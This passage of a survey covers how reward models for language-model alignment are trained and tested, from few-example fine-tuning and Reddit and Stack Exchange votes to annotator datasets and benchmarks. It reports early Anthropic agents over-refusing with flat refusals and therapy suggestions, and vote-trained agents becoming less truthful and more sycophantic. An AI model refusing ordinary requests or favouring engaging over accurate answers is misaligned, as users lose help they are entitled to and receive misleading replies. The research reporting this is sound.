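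CDRRM, another recent method for reward models, stops improving after about 3,000 training samples, not far above the minimum of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found in their simulations. The plateau may mean that fixing the remaining errors requires a different kind of data, rather than that the model has learned everything about people's preferences. Pretraining on forum votes can also make a small set of comparisons more useful.

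These savings apply to training reward models. A reward model that does well on a benchmark can still be overoptimized when an agent trains on its scores.

### A few good examples instead of comparisons

Developers can change a model with much less data if they use only supervised fine-tuning, without comparisons. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, trained GPT-3 on 80 question-answer pairs of 40 to 340 words each. They first wrote positions on eight sensitive subjects. On human characteristics, for example, they wanted the model to oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. A professional writer then answered questions such as "What makes a person beautiful?" in line with these positions. Ten of the questions targeted subjects on which the model had done badly, and the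 other 70 covered broad topics such as history and technology.

The researchers also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to check whether careful prose alone would make a model sound better. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, scored how well it matched the intended position. The models trained on the 80 texts scored higher than both the original and the control models, and the largest models improved the most. The models trained on the 80 texts also gave the least toxic answers, and the original models gave the most toxic. Most of their scores for general ability stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

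This experiment comes closest of all these to a change in values. The test questions did not tell the model which position to take, and 34 of the 40 had no similar question in the training set. But the raters checked the answers against positions that two researchers had chosen, and every test was a single question in the same format as the training data. It is unknown whether the model would keep to its position when a user argued back, or apply it in a different kind of task. The results for the models' associations were more mixed than those for their answers. The trained models no longer described Jewish people mainly with insults or references to genocide, but they began to favour "intelligence", which is also a stereotype.

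The best-known experiment of this kind, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), trained the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 examples from community websites, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. Many of the answers the researchers wrote began by acknowledging the question.

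Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, then the leading model, and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different base models, so either the base model or the training could account for the result, and it does not show that 1,000 examples can replace RLHF. The comparison with Alpaca is better evidence about training because Alpaca had the same base model as LIMA. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA even though Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples.

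Experiments on a smaller model suggest why. When trained on 2,000 answers from the forum network Stack Exchange that had been filtered for quality and style, the model scored half a point higher on a six-point scale than when trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Adding more examples without more varied prompts improved scores very little. However, ChatGPT did the scoring, and it may have given the filtered version higher scores because the filters favoured the style of an AI assistant.

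LIMA's training set included 13 answers that refused a harmful request in whole or in part. These were enough to teach the model how to phrase a refusal, but not to recognize reliably when one was needed. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, and to six of ten prompts with malicious intent. It could refuse to give out a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to respond unsafely when the user's bad intention was only implied.

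### What the base model already knows

Zhou and colleagues propose the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain how just 80 or 1,000 texts can change how a model behaves after it has been trained on a large part of the internet. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it only which style or format to use with people. A few examples would be enough for this because the model can already write in many styles.

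Several of the results above fit this idea. Solaiman and Dennison guess that their model drew on similar passages in its pretraining data, which would explain why 80 texts affected answers to unrelated questions and why the largest models changed most. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, although its training data were about 96% English. It often replied to the French instructions in English. Its training used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. A well-chosen prompt also made GPT-3's answers noticeably better without changing the model.

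*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) presents evidence against the strict version of the hypothesis, which holds that alignment only has to teach a model how to talk to people. It compares a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with one trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either mathematics problems or questions that take several steps of reasoning. The task-specific examples gave far better results on those tasks. If the strict version were true, the general examples should have improved the model's mathematics nearly as much.

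This experiment also exposes a weakness in the evidence for LIMA. Zhou and colleagues relied mainly on people's preferences between answers, and a fluent answer in the right format can win such a comparison even if its reasoning is poor. Style helps much less on a test with correct answers. But the 1,000 problems may have drawn out a way of working through problems that the base model already had, and that LIMA's examples seldom required, rather than taught it new mathematics. The claim that training teaches only style looks wrong, but both sets of results fit a looser claim that small datasets mostly select among things the base model can already do.

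This looser claim implies that small datasets should be able to push a model's values towards almost any position that is common in its pretraining data, good or bad. Solaiman and Dennison say this about their own method. They also warn that it may work poorly for cultures that those data hardly cover, since there is less for the examples to draw out. A model that has learned to select one kind of answer may also still be able to give the others. InstructGPT became more toxic when asked to be, and audits have found that reward models keep some of the values of the base models they started from.

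## Ranking models trained on forum votes and tested against human judges

People on forums such as Reddit vote on each other's comments in far greater numbers than any company could pay annotators to match. The votes are available to download, which is useful because even a hundred times more comparisons may bring only a modest gain. But voters aren't choosing the reply they would want from a conversational agent. Researchers can check whether votes reflect that preference by training a model on them and comparing its choices with those of people who judge replies directly.

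### Turning votes into comparisons

*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2020) introduced DialogRPT, a set of ranking models trained on 133 million pairs of replies, most of them from Reddit users. Chatbots of the time often gave bland replies because they had learned to produce whatever was likely to come next. The researchers wanted to select the candidate reply that people would find most engaging.

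In a Reddit discussion, people comment on a post and then on each other's comments, forming a tree. The researchers counted three kinds of reaction to a comment. Width is the number of direct replies, depth is the length of the longest chain of replies below the comment, and updown is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. A comment with 17 upvotes, 3 downvotes and three direct replies, one of which received a reply of its own, has a width of 3, a depth of 2 and an updown score of 14. Width and depth are closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but their correlations with updown are only 0.35 and 0.33. The researchers guess that many people who like a comment vote for it and see no need to reply.

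Raw vote and reply counts are a poor measure of quality. A dull comment in a busy community can collect more votes than a good one in a quiet community, and a small share of threads receives most of the votes and replies. Early comments also get more votes and replies, partly because more people see them. People may vote for a comment because others already have.

DialogRPT's pairing rules remove some of these effects. Both replies must respond to the same context, meaning the same post and chain of earlier comments, so neither gains from a more popular subject or community. They must also have been posted within an hour of each other, though even a few minutes' head start can matter in a fast-moving thread. The winner's score must exceed the loser's by a minimum amount, and a reply with more downvotes than upvotes cannot be the winner.

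The model gives each reply a number h, which the function σ converts to a score between 0 and 1. Training uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as for a reward model, with the crowd's reaction in place of an annotator's choice. In one example, the model trained on votes scores replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing). It gives 0.17 to "Me too!" and 0.61 to a reply that offers a free textbook. The values of h are about −1.58 and 0.46, and their difference implies an 88% chance that the textbook reply gets more votes. The model trained on depth gives its highest score to "Can you tell me how it works?", which invites a longer exchange.

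Only about 41 million of the 133 million pairs record which reply had more net upvotes. Another 47 million record width or depth. The remaining 46 million or so pair a real reply with a fake one and contain no feedback. The fake is either a random comment from elsewhere or a reply generated by a chatbot called DialoGPT. The researchers used these pairs to train a fourth model, which estimates how human-like a reply is.

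### Predicting votes

The researchers trained on discussions from 2011 and 2012 and tested each model on 5,000 pairs from 2013. They compared DialogRPT with much simpler methods. One scored a reply by the average feedback that its words had received in other replies, and another used only the reply's length. A third chose the reply with lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method chose the reply with more feedback.

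| Signal | DialogRPT | Words | Length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct replies (width) | 75.2% | 59.6% | 59.5% | 51.3% |
| Depth of thread | 69.5% | 58.4% | 54.3% | 50.8% |
| Net upvotes (updown) | 68.3% | 57.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |

Perplexity was almost useless for this task. The results for words and length suggest that some feedback follows surface features. Replies containing "lol", "wow" or "nice" tended to receive little feedback, while those with "anyone" or "why" drew more replies. DialogRPT did much better than the methods based on words or length, so it had learned more than these surface features.

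The pairing rules exclude near ties, which makes these figures higher than they would be for random pairs of replies. A model trained on direct replies predicted net upvotes only 60% of the time, so a reply that starts a conversation is often not the one people vote for.

### DialogRPT's test against human judges

The researchers also tested whether people would prefer the replies that DialogRPT ranks highly in an ordinary conversation, which these figures don't measure. They showed judges 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies and asked which they would prefer to send or receive. Five people judged each pair. They saw both replies under the same conditions, so neither appeared earlier or had a visible score.

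To predict these choices, the researchers combined the four models:

score = q × (a·updown + b·depth + c·width).

Here q is the estimate of human-likeness, and the other terms are the scores of the three feedback models. The researchers fitted the weights a, b and c to the judges' choices on nine tenths of the pairs and tested them on the remaining tenth. They did this ten times, holding out a different tenth each time.

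| Ranking method | Accuracy | Correlation with judges |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 53.9% | 0.08 |
| The three feedback scores, without human-likeness | 62.9% | 0.20 |
| Human-likeness × width | 74.9% | 0.47 |
| Human-likeness × depth | 76.2% | 0.47 |
| Human-likeness × updown | 76.0% | 0.47 |
| All four models | 79.2% | 0.52 |

The feedback scores partly predict the judges' preferences. They were right 63% of the time on machine-written replies, although they were trained only on human-written ones. But much of the full model's success came from the human-likeness classifier, which raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. The choice of feedback score to combine with the classifier made little difference. Gao, Zhang and colleagues report no result for the classifier alone, so it is impossible to tell how much the votes added to it.

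The classifier had an advantage in this test because it had trained on millions of DialoGPT's replies and could recognize typical faults of machine-written text. Chatbots in 2020 still made many such mistakes, and judges probably rejected an unnatural reply before considering whether the other was interesting. Such a classifier would be much less useful for ranking replies from a modern agent, because nearly all of them are fluent.

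The fitted weights were 1.0 for updown, 0.48 for depth and −0.50 for width. DialogRPT predicted width, the number of direct replies, better than the other signals, yet width got a negative weight when the weights were fitted to the judges' choices. One possible reason is that a question to everybody ("Can anyone recommend a nice review paper?") draws many answers on a forum but sounds odd in a conversation between two people. The negative sign is uncertain, because width and depth are so closely related that a small sample can easily give them opposite signs. The weights for combining models trained on 88 million Reddit pairs came from 1,000 pairs rated by human judges. The votes could not have supplied these weights, because they don't show which kind of popularity matters outside the forum.

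### Votes as a first stage of training

If votes need correcting by a smaller set of human judgements, developers can make the correction during training. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried this at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, calling it preference model pretraining. They trained a language model on millions of public comparisons, then on the small dataset they cared about.

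The public data included 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million pairs of comments from selected Reddit communities, and 1.4 million pairs of passages from Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia pairs, the better text was the passage after an editor had undone suspected vandalism. The researchers scored each Stack Exchange answer by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounding to a whole number, and adding a point if the person who asked had accepted the answer. 1 upvote and 3 upvotes give different scores, but 100 and 110 give the same one, so small vote differences between popular answers don't produce a comparison.

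The researchers then trained the models on tasks such as choosing the better of two summaries, sensibly completing a description of an event, and making moral judgements. With only 500 comparisons for the new task, the first stage substantially improved accuracy for models above about a billion parameters. With 5,000, it still helped the large models, but less. Each of the three public sources helped on a variety of tasks. One of them, Wikipedia, contains no votes, so the benefit can't come only from learning what is popular. Some of it probably comes from practice at telling better text from worse.

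Two further results support this reading. First, the models did better on the new tasks when the first stage labelled each answer simply as good or bad instead of ranking the answers. The advantage was about 5 percentage points with 500 comparisons and 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking from one forum when the new task ranks answers differently, and an experiment with artificial data supported this. Second, training on the comparisons alone in the first stage helped when there was little new data but eventually did worse than skipping that stage. The benefit lasted only when the model also learned to predict the text of the better answer. The researchers hypothesize that models trained on comparisons alone learn trivial features, such as length, that don't carry over to new tasks.

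They also tried replacing the worse comment in each Reddit pair with a machine-written one. This worked considerably better for completing descriptions and somewhat better for summaries, perhaps because both tests contained machine-written text. Similarly, for DialogRPT, learning to recognize machine-written replies was more useful than learning which replies got more votes.

### Better pairs from Reddit

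Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford released a public dataset of this kind, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), with 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Because older comments have had more time to collect votes, SHP includes only pairs in which the higher-scoring comment was posted later. This is stricter than the one-hour rule, but it excludes pairs in which the better comment came first.

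A ranking model trained on all 18 communities predicted the votes with 72% to 73% accuracy overall, and 65% to 80% in individual communities. Models trained on one community, such as cooking, performed poorly on an unrelated one, such as cars. Votes seem to depend on the community as well as the answer. *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, a 2026 audit of Reddit's AI search, cites earlier findings that upvotes reflect how comments are written and which behaviour a community rewards.

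The timing rule can't correct for voters who influence each other. Reddit displays scores, and a high score attracts more votes, so the result may differ from what the same people would choose independently. The dataset's documentation also warns that the preferred answer is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no evidence. *The myopia of crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2017) studied how users of 250 Stack Exchange communities choose the best answers, and its results suggest that users do not evaluate all the available answers. A good answer can therefore lose because few voters read it.

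SHP remains in use despite these limits, and a larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds data from Stack Exchange. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains agents on four of the SHP communities and measures their alignment with SteamSHP, a ranking model trained partly on SHP. A high score shows that an agent writes what SteamSHP predicts Reddit users will like. Showing that people would prefer its answers requires a separate test with human judges.

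### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University (2025) asked whether votes would be a better guide to human preferences in large enough numbers. They first compared three forums. For each, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs and tested it on the choices of visitors to the comparison website Arena. The model trained on Stack Exchange agreed with the visitors 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. The Stack Exchange model also came first on every other test.

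A model trained only on votes on mathematics answers did just as well, with 62.9% agreement. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences carry over from one subject to another. Differences between the tests may explain why preferences transferred poorly between Reddit communities. The Stanford researchers tried to predict votes in another community with its own habits, whereas Wang and colleagues tested on comparisons from outside the forum. Stack Exchange also moderates its sites fairly strictly, so its communities may reward more similar answers.

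The size of a winner's lead made almost no difference either. Models trained on pairs with a lead of one or two votes agreed with Arena visitors 63.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those trained on leads of 11 or more. This is surprising because the Stanford researchers had found that pairs with a large lead gave a stronger signal. But they tested this by predicting Reddit votes, and a bigger lead may reflect a comment's popularity on the forum more than its appeal to anyone else.

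Wang and colleagues then collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They chose two answers at random and required only that their net votes differ, counting acceptance by the person who asked as an extra upvote. They describe no correction for when answers were posted, so older answers probably kept some of the advantage of having had longer to collect votes.

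Training on more votes steadily improved the models' ability to spot flawed answers, such as well-written ones with a factual error or ones that missed the question. Models of every size improved, and their test loss followed a power law, falling by about the same proportion each time the data doubled. Model size mattered more on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The smallest model did not improve on any of these tests, the middle one improved on a few but got worse on some of the harder ones, and the largest improved on all.

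Performance on subjective preferences did not improve steadily with more votes. Wang and colleagues measured it against judgements from Arena visitors, trained annotators working on the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4 following written guidelines. On all three, the test loss soon levelled off or rose as training continued. The 72-billion-parameter model was also no better than the 7-billion one.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 comparisons from a conventional preference dataset agreed with Arena visitors 65.5% of the time. With the same number of Stack Exchange pairs, as noted above, agreement was 62.8%, and 2 million pairs raised it only to 63.1%. The plateau with Stack Exchange votes was therefore not caused by people's disagreements with each other, which limit how well any model can predict their choices.

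### Separating style from content

Wang and colleagues suspected that style was hiding the models' progress. People who compare chatbot answers often favour long ones with headings and lists, but WorldPM gradually stopped doing so. Early in training, it picked the winning answer in a Stack Exchange pair about 82% of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. The first figure stayed roughly level while the second rose slowly throughout training, as the model came to rely less on length and learned to recognize good short answers as well.

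To measure the effect on the tests, the researchers used a style-control regression, a method adapted from Arena's own rankings. It predicts a judge's choice between answers A and B from

R = α·[r(A) − r(B)] + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄,

where r is the reward model's score and σ(R) is the predicted chance that the judge chose A. The four z terms describe differences in style: length in tokens, and the numbers of lists, headings and passages in bold. Each is the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, then rescaled. If A has 300 tokens and B has 100, the difference in length is (300 − 100)/(300 + 100), or 0.5 before rescaling.

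The regression finds the α and four β values that best fit the judges' choices. If judges prefer long answers, β₁ is positive and accounts for that preference, so a reward model is no longer penalized for ignoring length. For comparison, the researchers also fitted the formula with every β set to zero, which leaves only the reward model's score.

Controlling for style considerably improved the results on the choices of Arena visitors and GPT-4, and the improvement grew with more training and larger models. After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on human judgements but remained slightly behind on GPT-4's. The correction somewhat inflates the results, because it is fitted to the judges' taste using the same choices on which the model is tested. It also treats length purely as style, although a longer answer may win because it contains something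 useful that the other lacks.

### Two explanations for the missing trend

Wang and colleagues argue that the model was still improving but the judges also wanted something else, such as longer answers. One of their examples supports this. An Arena visitor asked whether, for all integers, a + c divides b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The visitor chose an answer with a false proof that it does over one with a correct counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. WorldPM scored the correct answer higher, which counted as an error on the test. But a few selected cases can't show how often this happens.

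In a further experiment, WorldPM chose the best of 256 answers from another model, and an AI judge evaluated the result. As training continued, WorldPM selected shorter answers. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, the results kept improving up to about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is told only to pick the best output from a human perspective, the largest model did best after just 600,000 pairs. Whether extra votes seemed to help therefore depended on the judge's instructions.

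The rival explanation is that forum votes measure something different from what the judges want. Someone who votes on Stack Exchange may reward a correct answer that will help other readers later, while an Arena visitor wants a reply that suits their own request now. These preferences overlap, which would explain why a model trained on votes does better than chance. But once the model has learned the overlap, more votes only refine its estimate of the forum's standards.

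Style accounts for part of the gap between the forum's standards and the judges'. After the correction for style, larger models did better but more votes still did not help, which Wang and colleagues call an open question. Style explains the HelpSteer2 results even less well. Its annotators worked under strict quality control, and the correction barely changed their results, yet more votes did not bring the model closer to their choices either. The rival explanation is therefore more convincing about why more votes did not help, while the researchers' own explains why larger models appeared no better. They also suspect that the votes conflict with the judges' preferences in other ways, which comes close to accepting the rival view.

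Wang and colleagues tested whether the votes were noisy by using an existing reward model to filter them. Removing the pairs in which it disagreed with the voters raised agreement with Arena visitors from 60.2% to 62.2% for the model trained on Quora and from 62.8% to 63.5% for the one trained on Stack Exchange. When they trained only on the removed Stack Exchange pairs, agreement fell to about 38%, well below chance, so the model had learned a consistent preference in the opposite direction. They conclude that these pairs express real preferences and not noise. But the filter had selected pairs that contradicted a reward model whose choices tend to match the human judges', so training on them would produce a low score whether the voters had made mistakes or had good reasons.

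*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies how reward models that write out a verdict, some after reasoning, improve with scale. It does not settle the question because it checks the verdicts against another model's preferences instead of human judges.

### What votes add to other comparisons

If votes capture only part of what judges want, a modest number of direct comparisons should supply some of the rest. Wang and colleagues tested this by training models on three preference datasets of very different sizes, with and without first training them on the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The table shows the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model after the correction for style, first without the votes and then with them.

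| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of Arena visitors | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| Mathematics problems | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Spotting flawed answers | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

The first stage, training on votes, helped most with the smallest dataset, as Askell and colleagues had found with much older models. On Arena visitors' choices, a model trained on votes and then on 7,000 comparisons did better than one trained on 100,000 comparisons without votes. Size was only part of the reason, because the small dataset came from careful annotators and did almost as well as the larger one even without votes. With 800,000 comparisons, votes raised agreement with Arena visitors by less than one percentage point. The gains in mathematics were much bigger, which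 fits the pattern from the first stage. Results on safety tests were mixed.

The researchers also used both kinds of reward model to train an agent with reinforcement learning. The agent did better on all five of Alibaba's internal tests when the reward model had been trained on the votes, by about 1 percentage point on open questions and 8 on programming. An AI model judges the answers in these tests, following Arena Hard's method, so they are weaker evidence about human preferences than the Arena choices. Wang and colleagues expect progress on subjective preferences to depend more on better ways of collecting judgements than on more votes.

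### Votes as the reward

DialogRPT only ranked replies that another model had written, but its creators suggested using the scores as a reward for reinforcement learning. Scott and Roberts (2026) did this in *KARMA* with a new reward model, without comparisons from annotators to correct it. They trained the 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 360,000 Reddit comments, counting a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment above it. The model classified new comments correctly 71% of the time. They then used it to train six language models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, each once on ordinary chat prompts and once on Reddit conversations.

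Training on ordinary chat prompts made the models slightly better at recognizing humour and made five of the six less toxic. But all six scored lower on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods. Their scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so the models had probably not forgotten the facts. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward favours engaging answers over accurate ones. Three of the six models became more truthful when trained on Reddit conversations, although Scott and Roberts describe the loss of truthfulness as consistent.

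A second experiment concerns confounds. Scott and Roberts trained another reward model that also received the name of the Reddit community and the time of posting. It predicted comment scores better, by around 3% to 4% on the usual measures. One of the two agents trained with it became worse than the original model at recognizing humour, and more toxic and sycophantic. The other showed no such clear decline, so the evidence is thin. The likely explanation is that community and time help to predict a comment's score without revealing anything about the quality of the reply. DialogRPT's pairing rules were meant to keep such information out of the comparisons. The experiment used only automatic tests, so it is unknown which of these agents people would have preferred to talk to.

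## Reward models trained on annotators' comparisons and tested against human judges

People often disagree even when they compare answers directly, so no model can predict every choice. A reward model's accuracy therefore means little unless the reader also knows how often the judges agree with each other.

### How people made the main datasets

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to talk with language models. At each turn a worker saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. In one task, workers asked for help with things like editing a document and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply.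 The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

The researchers largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They spot-checked the workers' writing but not their choices, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well. They left out comparisons in which the worker reported only the weakest preference. Workers knew that "lying isn't helpful", but the researchers didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies containing links that did not work. When the researchers chose a group of workers to keep working with, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data.

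*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the next large public dataset, which was made by volunteers. More than 13,500 people wrote prompts, played the assistant, rated messages and ranked rival replies. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, nearly all written by people. The guidelines called for polite, helpful, concise and friendly replies. Contributors earned points when others ranked their replies highly, and moderators watched a "Trollboard" of those with the most complaints against them. These checks could remove abuse, but the contributors were still not representative. In a survey with 270 responses, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26. A small number of enthusiasts also did much of the work.

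Reinforcement learning based on the volunteers' rankings raised a 30-billion-parameter model's chat rating to 1068, from 979 for a version trained only by imitation, but lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the reward model was part of the cause of these uneven results, because it was trained on replies written by people and then used to score replies generated by a machine.

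NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are more tightly controlled. HelpSteer2 has 10,679 prompts with two answers each, according to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), and annotators rated every answer on five qualities. The instructions in *HelpSteer2* (2024) define each score on the rating scales. An answer gets the top correctness score of 4 only if it includes every necessary detail and nothing false or misleading. An accurate answer with a small omission gets a 3.

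For the successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. Three to five people judged each pair independently, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction. They justified each choice in a sentence or two, and could search the web but not consult an AI model.

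The researchers then kept the three judgements of each pair that agreed best, and discarded the pair if even these were more than two points apart. They report agreement of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and attribute part of this to the filtering. The figure covers only the pairs and judgements that were kept, so it doesn't measure how often qualified people agree about two answers in general.

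### What reward models learned from Anthropic's comparisons

Bai and colleagues trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithms of the number of comparisons and of model size, so each doubling of either one added about the same amount. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same pattern for summaries, though Bai and colleagues' results had some irregularities.

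Accuracy also depended on which answers the reward model had to compare. A model trained on all the helpfulness and harmlessness data was right 74% of the time on replies from the earliest agent, 70% on replies that an earlier reward model had selected as the best of several, and 67% on replies from agents trained with RLHF. Good answers are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones, but comparisons between them are more useful for training. With the dataset held at about 44,000 comparisons, crowdworkers clearly preferred an agent whose training data included replies from improved agents to one trained only on the earliest replies.

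Anthropic's researchers judged some 320 of the comparisons and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with about 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. It could do this without understanding helpfulness better than the workers who trained it, because a model that has learned the typical choice doesn't reproduce individual workers' slips and quirks.

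On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model scored 86%, compared with an average of 75% for people. Its three most confident mistakes were all similar. In the worst, someone asks how US presidential elections work. The model strongly preferred a fluent answer that wrongly gave the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538) to one that admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The researchers had written the fluent answer themselves, so it was unlike the training data. But the workers seldom checked facts, so their comparisons were unlikely to teach a model to catch such errors.

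Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Scoring below 50% implies that the model had learned a consistent pattern that the other task reverses. For example, the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Training on a mixture of both kinds of comparisons largely solved this for big models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest. They suggest that a large model first identifies the kind of request and then applies the matching standard.

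The conflict came back when Bai and colleagues trained agents. Some early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers trace this to their own instructions, which had red-teaming workers pick the more harmful reply and continue the conversation from there. As a result, the data covered in detail what not to say but rarely included an excellent reply to a harmful request, such as one that talks the person out of it. Flat refusals scored very well and were easy to learn. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed the problem, and the researchers advise others to ask workers for the best reply rather than the more harmful one.

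### The ceiling that disagreement sets

If two randomly chosen annotators prefer the same answer 73% of the time, how often could a perfect reward model predict one annotator's choice?

For any pair of answers, let q be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular one, so q lies between one half and 1. Two annotators agree if both choose the popular answer or both choose the other:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

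A predictor does best by always choosing the popular answer, which is right with probability q. The highest expected accuracy is therefore the average of q over all the pairs, which depends on how disagreement is distributed among them.

If disagreement is spread evenly, q is the same for every pair. Setting q² + (1 − q)² equal to 0.73 gives

q = ½ · (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) = ½ · (1 + √0.46) ≈ 0.84.

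At the other extreme, people are unanimous about a share s of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two people always agree on the unanimous pairs and agree half the time on the others, so s + ½(1 − s) = 0.73, which gives s = 0.46. The best predictor is right on all of the 46% and on half of the remaining 54%, for a total of 73%.

Every other pattern falls between these two. To see why, let u = 2q − 1, which runs from 0 to 1. Agreement on a pair is then (1 + u²)/2, and the predictor's accuracy is (1 + u)/2. An agreement rate of 73% means the average of u² is 0.46, so the average of u must lie between 0.46 and its square root, 0.68.

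A reward model that scores 70% could therefore be close to the best achievable score or well below it. If disagreement is concentrated, the ceiling is 73%, and the model has gained 20 of the 23 points available above guessing. If disagreement is spread evenly, the ceiling is 84%, and the model has gained 20 of 34.

Determining which case applies takes at least four judgements per pair, because with three, both cases produce a unanimous verdict on about 60% of pairs. With four, the judges would split two–two on about 11% of pairs if disagreement is spread evenly across pairs, and on 20% if it is concentrated in some of them. HelpSteer3 discarded outlying judgements, which removes the evidence needed to distinguish the two cases.

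The ceiling also depends on the kind of label. If the correct answer is the majority choice of three annotators instead of one person's choice, the ceiling for evenly spread disagreement rises from 84% to 93%, while the other ceiling stays at 73%. Accuracy on single votes is therefore not comparable with accuracy on majority votes. The ceiling applies only to models that give each answer the same score for all annotators. A model that accounted for each annotator's consistent preferences could exceed it.

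Some models probably still fall short for reasons other than human disagreement. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on Anthropic's comparisons, and none reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74. This measure is related to pairwise accuracy, and 0.5 is chance. When they added four simple measurements (an answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal), the best model reached 0.84. The comparisons were the same, so disagreement among the workers can't have caused all of the original shortfall.

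### What benchmark accuracy is worth

Developers usually compare reward models on public benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first to be widely used. Each of its 2,985 items covers chat, reasoning or safety and has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. A reward model passes an item if it scores the chosen answer higher. Many items are designed to have a right answer, such as those that pair working code with buggy code. The best models now exceed 95%, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues regard the benchmark as no longer useful for evaluating them. They also point out that in the mathematics items, only the chosen solutions put the result in a box, so a model can pass by recognizing the format.

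*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. The reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. One new category uses questions with several right answers. If someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model scores "red" and "green" about equally and both well above any wrong answer. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original.

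The real test of a reward model is the quality of the agent it produces. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran this expensive test on nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used its scores to make a preference dataset. They then trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter agent on each dataset by direct preference optimization, and put the nine trained agents on Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

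They compared these votes with their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. It contains 16,038 earlier choices by Arena visitors, along with 2,555 questions whose answers a program can check. The table shows six of the nine reward models. The agreement figures for the lower four come from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026).

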